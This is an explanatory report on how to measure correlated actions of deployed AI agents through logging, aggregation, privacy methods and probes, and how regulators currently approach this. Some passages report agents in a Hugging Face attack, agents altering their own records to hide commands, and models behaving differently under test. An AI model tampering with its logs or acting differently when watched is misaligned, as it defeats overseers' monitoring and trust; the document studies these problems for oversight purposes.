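Market liquidity, the amount traders can sell without moving the price much, is the hardest of these capacities to plan for. If each of the 1,000 cases were a $100,000 sale, buyers would have to absorb about $2 million in an ordinary hour and $100 million in the hour of the shared failure. An operator can't add buyers the way it can hire more reviewers. Buyers may also hold back when they see heavy selling, so an estimate based on calm days could be far too high for a day of heavy selling.

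This makes a cap on sales more attractive than it would be for a review desk. A cap on daily trading also softened the fall in Kohli's simulated market. But clients who need their money have to wait, and if the agents can anticipate the cap, they may all try to sell before it takes effect, which would make the surge happen earlier.

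## The data needed to estimate correlation among deployed agents

To choose a sensible capacity, the planner of the review desk needed to know that all 1,000 agents send a case in about one hour out of 1,000. Nobody can look up that number for deployed agents. Electric utilities get theirs through load research, using their own meters, which only have to record power and time. Records of agents' actions need more fields, and they are spread across developers, deployers and affected services, such as a warehouse that receives the agents' orders.

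### What each record needs to contain

The system prompt in the table is the standing set of instructions that a deployer gives to every instance.

| Field | What goes wrong without it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | One instance that acts ten times looks like ten instances, so the agent coincidence factor and participation share are both wrong | Deployer |
| Model and exact version | Nobody can calculate a correlation for copies of one model, or tell when an estimate is out of date | Developer |
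| System prompt and tools | The effect of shared instructions looks like an effect of the shared model | Deployer |
| Deployer | Correlation within one company's agents gets mixed up with correlation between companies | Developer, from its customer accounts |
| Synchronized time | The agent coincidence factor and any correlation over time are meaningless | All three, on separate clocks |
| Type and size of action | Nobody can add up the load on a shared resource or weight the factor by size | Deployer and affected service |
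| Triggering input | A common cause looks the same as communication between agents | Deployer |
| Number of instances that could have acted but did not | The participation share and pairwise correlation have no denominator | Deployer |

The deployer should assign the instance identifier, because names that agents choose can mislead. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two agents with the same task both took names beginning with PHASEONE. METR's investigators at first thought that PHASEONE was a phase of one of the agents' projects.

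The affected service can't count the instances that did nothing, because an agent that orders nothing never contacts the warehouse. A deployer can count them, and one count per time window is enough to determine the denominator, which was uncertain for the attack on Hugging Face.

The triggering input is the most sensitive field, since it may contain a customer's documents. A deployer can instead store a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text. Two instances that read the same document then have the same code in their records. The deployer should fingerprint each document or web page separately, because changing one character changes the whole code. A full prompt usually contains something unique, such as a customer's name, so its fingerprint would almost never match another. Messages from other agents need their own label, or a mistake that spread by message will appear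 to have a common cause.

The developer may be unable to collect some of these fields. If a deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer has no record of what the agents do. Even when the developer hosts the model, it may see that an agent asked to place an order but not whether the warehouse accepted the order.

Different companies may then hold the two halves of a record and be unable to share their data. *When Data Can't Meet* (Chakraborty, Auddy and Cai, 2025) studies this kind of problem, in which one server holds all the values of one quantity, another holds all the values of a second, and each can release only privacy-protected statistics. A developer and a warehouse could use such a method to estimate how the kind of input relates to the size of an order. They would still need a common identifier or time to match the values.

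A deployer that can't log everything should log a sample of agents continuously rather than all agents in a sample of hours. The Finnish utilities made the same choice with their recorders. Continuously logging ten of the review desk's 1,000 agents would reveal every hour in which all the agents send a case, because ten independent agents would almost never all send one in the same hour. Logging all 1,000 agents in a random 1% of hours would catch, on average, only one such event in 100. Ten agents would be too few, though, if each event affected only 3% of the 1,000.

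### Average correlation from totals

A thousand agents make 499,500 pairs, but an analyst doesn't have to compare them. The formula for correlated homes links the average correlation to the variance of the total, and solving it for ρ gives

ρ = (variance of the total ÷ sum of individual variances − 1) ÷ (N − 1).

At the review desk, each agent sends a case in 2% of hours. Its own variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the 1,000 individual variances add up to 19.6. If the agents were independent, the hourly total would have the same variance. Suppose the desk's records show a variance of 979:

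ρ = (979/19.6 − 1)/999 = 0.049, or about 0.05.

The desk can calculate the variance of the total from its own hourly counts. The deployer supplies the other number, which it can calculate from each agent's rate of sending cases alone. Neither has to share individual records with the other.

The formula is exact if every agent has the same variance, but it tends to underestimate the correlation when a few agents are much more active than the rest. Kohli avoids this by standardising each agent's trades, subtracting the agent's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every agent then has a variance of 1, and the formula gives the simple average correlation over all pairs.

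Daily patterns inflate the estimated correlation. Suppose 1,000 agents each send a case in 4% of daytime hours and never at night. The average is 2%, and the individual variances add up to 19.6. But the total swings between about 40 cases an hour by day and none at night, so its variance is 419. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.02 and an effective number of 47 agents, although the agents are independent once the hour is known.

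An analyst can remove the daily pattern by subtracting the average for each hour of the day before calculating the variances. In this example, the correlation then drops to zero. The adjusted figure helps show whether something other than the timetable links the agents, but a capacity planner needs the unadjusted figure because a daily rush still takes up capacity.

The hourly totals are worth keeping even after ρ is known. A correlation of 0.049 is compatible with a peak of 114 cases or 1,000, and only the totals can show which occurred. Correlation also doesn't measure how much the agents do. In Kohli's simulated economies, the average correlation of agents' trades in the first half of the record explained about 1% of the variation in later agent-caused losses, while the volatility of their total trading explained 35%.

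### Adding up totals across companies

When agents belong to many deployers, no single company has the total. Kohli proposes a way for investment platforms to compute it together without revealing their clients' trades. Each platform standardises every client's net trade for the day, cuts off extreme values and adds up the results. The platforms then combine their sums.

Secure aggregation lets several parties learn a total without revealing what each one contributed. In a simple version, every pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose platforms A, B and C have sums of 12, 30 and 8. A and B agree on 400, A and C on 150, and B and C on 700:

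| Platform | What it sends |
|---|---|
| A | 12 + 400 + 150 = 562 |
| B | 30 − 400 + 700 = 330 |
| C | 8 − 150 − 700 = −842 |

The three numbers add up to 50, the correct total, because every secret number is added once and subtracted once. A supervisor who receives the numbers can't learn anything useful from them individually.

A total can still reveal one client's trade, because a supervisor who knew all the other trades could subtract them from it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, chosen so that any published result is almost as likely with a given client's data as without it. The parameter ε sets how strict this protection is. At ε = 0.5, including one client can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65, apart from a very small allowance for exceptions.

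According to *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025), protecting each person's data before it is combined often takes so much noise that the result is unusable, but secure aggregation can reduce the noise substantially. If a million clients each added enough noise to hide their own data, the noise in the total would be 1,000 times as large as one client's. With secure aggregation, the total needs only about as much noise as would hide one client.

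The supervisor knows how much variance the noise contributes and can subtract it. If S is the noisy total of the standardised trades on one day, then

effective number = N² ÷ (average of S² − variance of the noise).

Kohli tested this on simulated trades, with ε covering all 1,260 daily totals over five years. At ε = 0.5, the noise changed the estimated effective number by a median of 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with ten million. The noise has less effect in larger groups because it stays the same size, while the part of the total that comes from correlated trading grows with the number of clients.

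Acting on a single day's total is harder, because there is no long record over which the noise can average out. Kohli also used the noisy totals to trigger a cap on the agents' trading. With 100,000 clients and ε = 0.5, the noise triggered the cap on 23 extra days in every 100, but with ten million clients it caused no extra days.

This method suits daily trades better than rare actions. An agent that acts in 2% of hours has a standardised value of 7 when it acts, and one that acts in 0.1% of hours has a value of about 32. A cutoff chosen for ordinary trades would shrink these values and hide much of a joint event, but one high enough to keep them would need proportionally more noise. Kohli also assumes that platforms follow the protocol. A platform could submit a false sum, and the secrecy that protects its clients would make the error hard to trace.

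Similar infrastructure for agents is at an early stage. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, combines secure aggregation and differential privacy so that operators can learn from many customers' operational data without collecting it in one place. The draft aims to improve the systems rather than measure correlation, but the same method could also aggregate counts of actions.

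### A million agents and ten observations

Adding agents to a record does little to improve the accuracy of an estimated correlation. Kohli gives the typical relative error of the effective number, without privacy noise, as about √(2/T), where T is the number of time periods, and the formula doesn't include the number of agents. In a simulation with 2,000 agents and 750 periods, the error was 5.0%, close to the predicted 5.2%. For the 1,260 trading days, the formula predicts an error of 4%, which is 20 times the error that privacy noise adds for 100,000 clients.

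That formula assumes totals that follow a normal distribution and don't depend on the previous period. Rare joint events make the problem much worse. A 30-day record from the review desk would give one of these estimates, depending on how many hours it happens to contain in which every agent sends a case:

| Such hours in 30 days | Probability | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0 |
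| 1 | 35% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.13 |

The true value is about 0.05. Whether the agents look independent or strongly linked depends on a single hour, and logging more agents wouldn't change that.

Suppose a company has a million agents, and ten shared shocks reach all of them in a year. The share of agents that act varies from shock to shock with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The company has ten observations of how agents respond to a shock, so the average share has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The standard error would be almost the same with a thousand agents, because a thousand agents are enough to estimate the share for any one shock to within about 1.6 points.

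A record without any joint events gives only an upper bound on how often they occur. If such an event has probability p in each hour, independently of other hours, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So after 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without a joint event, the 95% upper bound is still about 3 in 1,000 hours, or 26 hours a year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without an event, or nearly three and a half years.

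Records from other companies add evidence only to the extent that the companies experience separate shocks. Ten companies with different instructions and documents may provide nearly ten times as much evidence about faulty documents as one company does, but hardly any more about a faulty model update that reaches them all on the same day.

### Field logs and controlled probes

An operator who can't wait years for shocks can create them with a controlled probe. The operator sends the same input to many instances in a test environment, where their actions have no real effect, and counts how many respond the same way. The studies of shared errors and the simulated markets are probes of this kind.

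A probe can include inputs that have never occurred in practice, but the inputs should vary. Suppose the responses of any two instances to the same input have a correlation of 0.5. Sending one input to 1,000 instances then provides about as much information as two independent responses. Sending 100 different inputs to ten instances each also produces 1,000 responses, but provides about as much information as 180 independent ones. Sending one input to many instances is useful for measuring the response to a particular input that worries the operator, but not for estimating how the agents respond to inputs in general.

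Predicting how many cases will arrive at once, and how often, requires field logs as well as probes, because probes can't show how often a shared input arrives. If a probe finds that 60% of instances send a case when they read a certain kind of damaged file, and the logs show that such a file reaches all 1,000 instances four times a year, the desk should expect about 600 cases at once four times a year.

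Agents may also behave differently in a test than in deployment. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions evidence that some AI models do. An operator can check for this by waiting until deployed agents receive a shared input, replaying it on test copies with the same system prompts and tools, and comparing the share of agents that act in each setting. A large gap would mean the other probe results need correcting or the test environment is missing something.

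Service outages can act as natural experiments on deployed systems. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use the same service for its outages to affect the market, but it doesn't show that they trade in the same direction when the service works.

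### Falsified records and old estimates

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how good a record of agents' joint action can be. Conditions were favorable because OpenAI had both developed the models and run the agents. Over three visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. It provided a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in a draft report.

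Even so, a small fraction of the activity was missing, and some agents had also communicated on other boards. The times METR reconstructed may also be slightly wrong, which could matter when the window is only a minute long. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits. An operator can't spend that much on every ordinary week, so it has good reason to record the fields at the time instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

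In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had also altered its own record so that it appeared to have run a different command in some places. METR saw only small-scale cases. Losing 7% of the records at random would barely change a coincidence factor, but copies of one model may hide the same kind of action. The missing records would then come from the windows with the most joint activity, and the group would look more independent than it is.

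The count should come from a system that the agents can't write to, such as the affected service. The warehouse, for example, has its own record of the orders it received. If the deployer's logs show 40 orders in a quarter-hour and the warehouse received 55, someone should find out why before calculating anything. The deployer can also route all actions through a separate program that records them, as long as the agents have no other way to act.

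An accurate estimate can go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Financial Stability Board guidance from October 2026 that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A utility's estimates also go out of date when customers buy heat pumps, but that takes years, while a developer can replace the model behind every instance in a day.

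Each new version restarts the count of hours without a joint event. If the developer updates the model every two months, no version accumulates more than about 1,460 hours, and the upper bound on the rate of joint events never drops below about 2 per 1,000 hours. The earlier record still has some value, because many shocks come from documents or outages unrelated to the version, but only a probe can provide quick evidence about the new model. A deployer could run the same set of shared inputs on the old and new versions side by side, adding new inputs from time to time in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

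### What organisations collect now

Developers publish studies of how people use their models. Anthropic's *Economic Index* and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, for example, sort large samples of conversations by task or purpose and report the share in each category. These shares could help in choosing which actions to measure, but the studies don't report how many instances took an action in the same minute, what triggered it or how many could have acted but did not. A developer that hosts its own model has the time and model version of each request, so it could publish peak counts for a few common actions without revealing any conversation.

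Identifiers for agents exist mainly to establish trust. Researchers have proposed identifiers for individual instances, and some agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, already digitally sign their web requests so that a website can check who runs them. A website could use these signatures to count requests from one company's agents in each minute. But the signatures don't identify the instance, the model version or the system prompt, and the counts would include only agents that contact that site.

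Incident-reporting rules focus on harm, so the reports omit some of the data needed to estimate correlation. The EU's AI Act includes a duty for providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, generally within 15 days. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, also within 15 days, and New York has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline. These reports may describe the model and the trigger in detail, but they don't include the number of instances that could have acted and did not, or data from the ordinary hours that an estimate needs for comparison. If a thousand instances make the same $50 mistake in one hour, each mistake may be too small to report.

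The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could contain most of the fields in the table, but each deployer keeps its own, and the requirement doesn't extend to combining them across companies.

Financial authorities have thought most about correlation but have little data on it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected any data on correlated markets, and some of that data came from asking firms to rank herding against other risks.

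The Board writes that direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models, are "not currently available". It suggests three proxies:

- the number of financial institutions that use each common model or source of training data
- statistical associations between the use of AI and the volatility or correlation of prices
- information on how much autonomy AI systems have in important markets

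The first proxy covers the model field, but not reliably, because some firms call a third-party model they have modified "third-party" and others call it "internally developed". The second could also mislead, since volatility barely changed in Kohli's simulation even when agents managed 15% of the market. None of the proxies includes instances, synchronized times or triggering inputs.

The US Census Bureau publishes more frequent data, with results from its business survey every two weeks, but the survey's questions on AI cover only whether a firm uses it to produce goods and services or plans to within six months.

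The Board's October 2026 guidance may lead to better records within firms. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. If a firm logged the time, type of action and instance for each request, it could calculate a coincidence factor for its own reviewers. Learning whether agents at different firms act together would still require combining those firms' logs.

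The Bank of England is studying herding directly. In April 2026, Breeden sent Parliament's Treasury Committee a letter promising tests focused on herding that could amplify sell-offs (CNA, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms weren't yet using agents in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, so there may have been little field data to collect. In November, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, also warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

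*Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. The tests take place in a simulated market under controlled conditions. According to a project poster, the aims include finding the causes of correlated behavior and trying out ways to influence it, and the project will produce a report with observations and metrics. Breeden says the work could also explore whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches to stop trading if faulty models cause a crash.

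Project Logos is a probe, so its researchers can record nearly every field in the table, including the managers that could have sold but did not. They can repeat the same shock with different models as often as they like. They can't observe the fields that depend on real deployers: which system prompts and tools firms use, how much money their agents control, and how often the same news reaches those agents at the same time.
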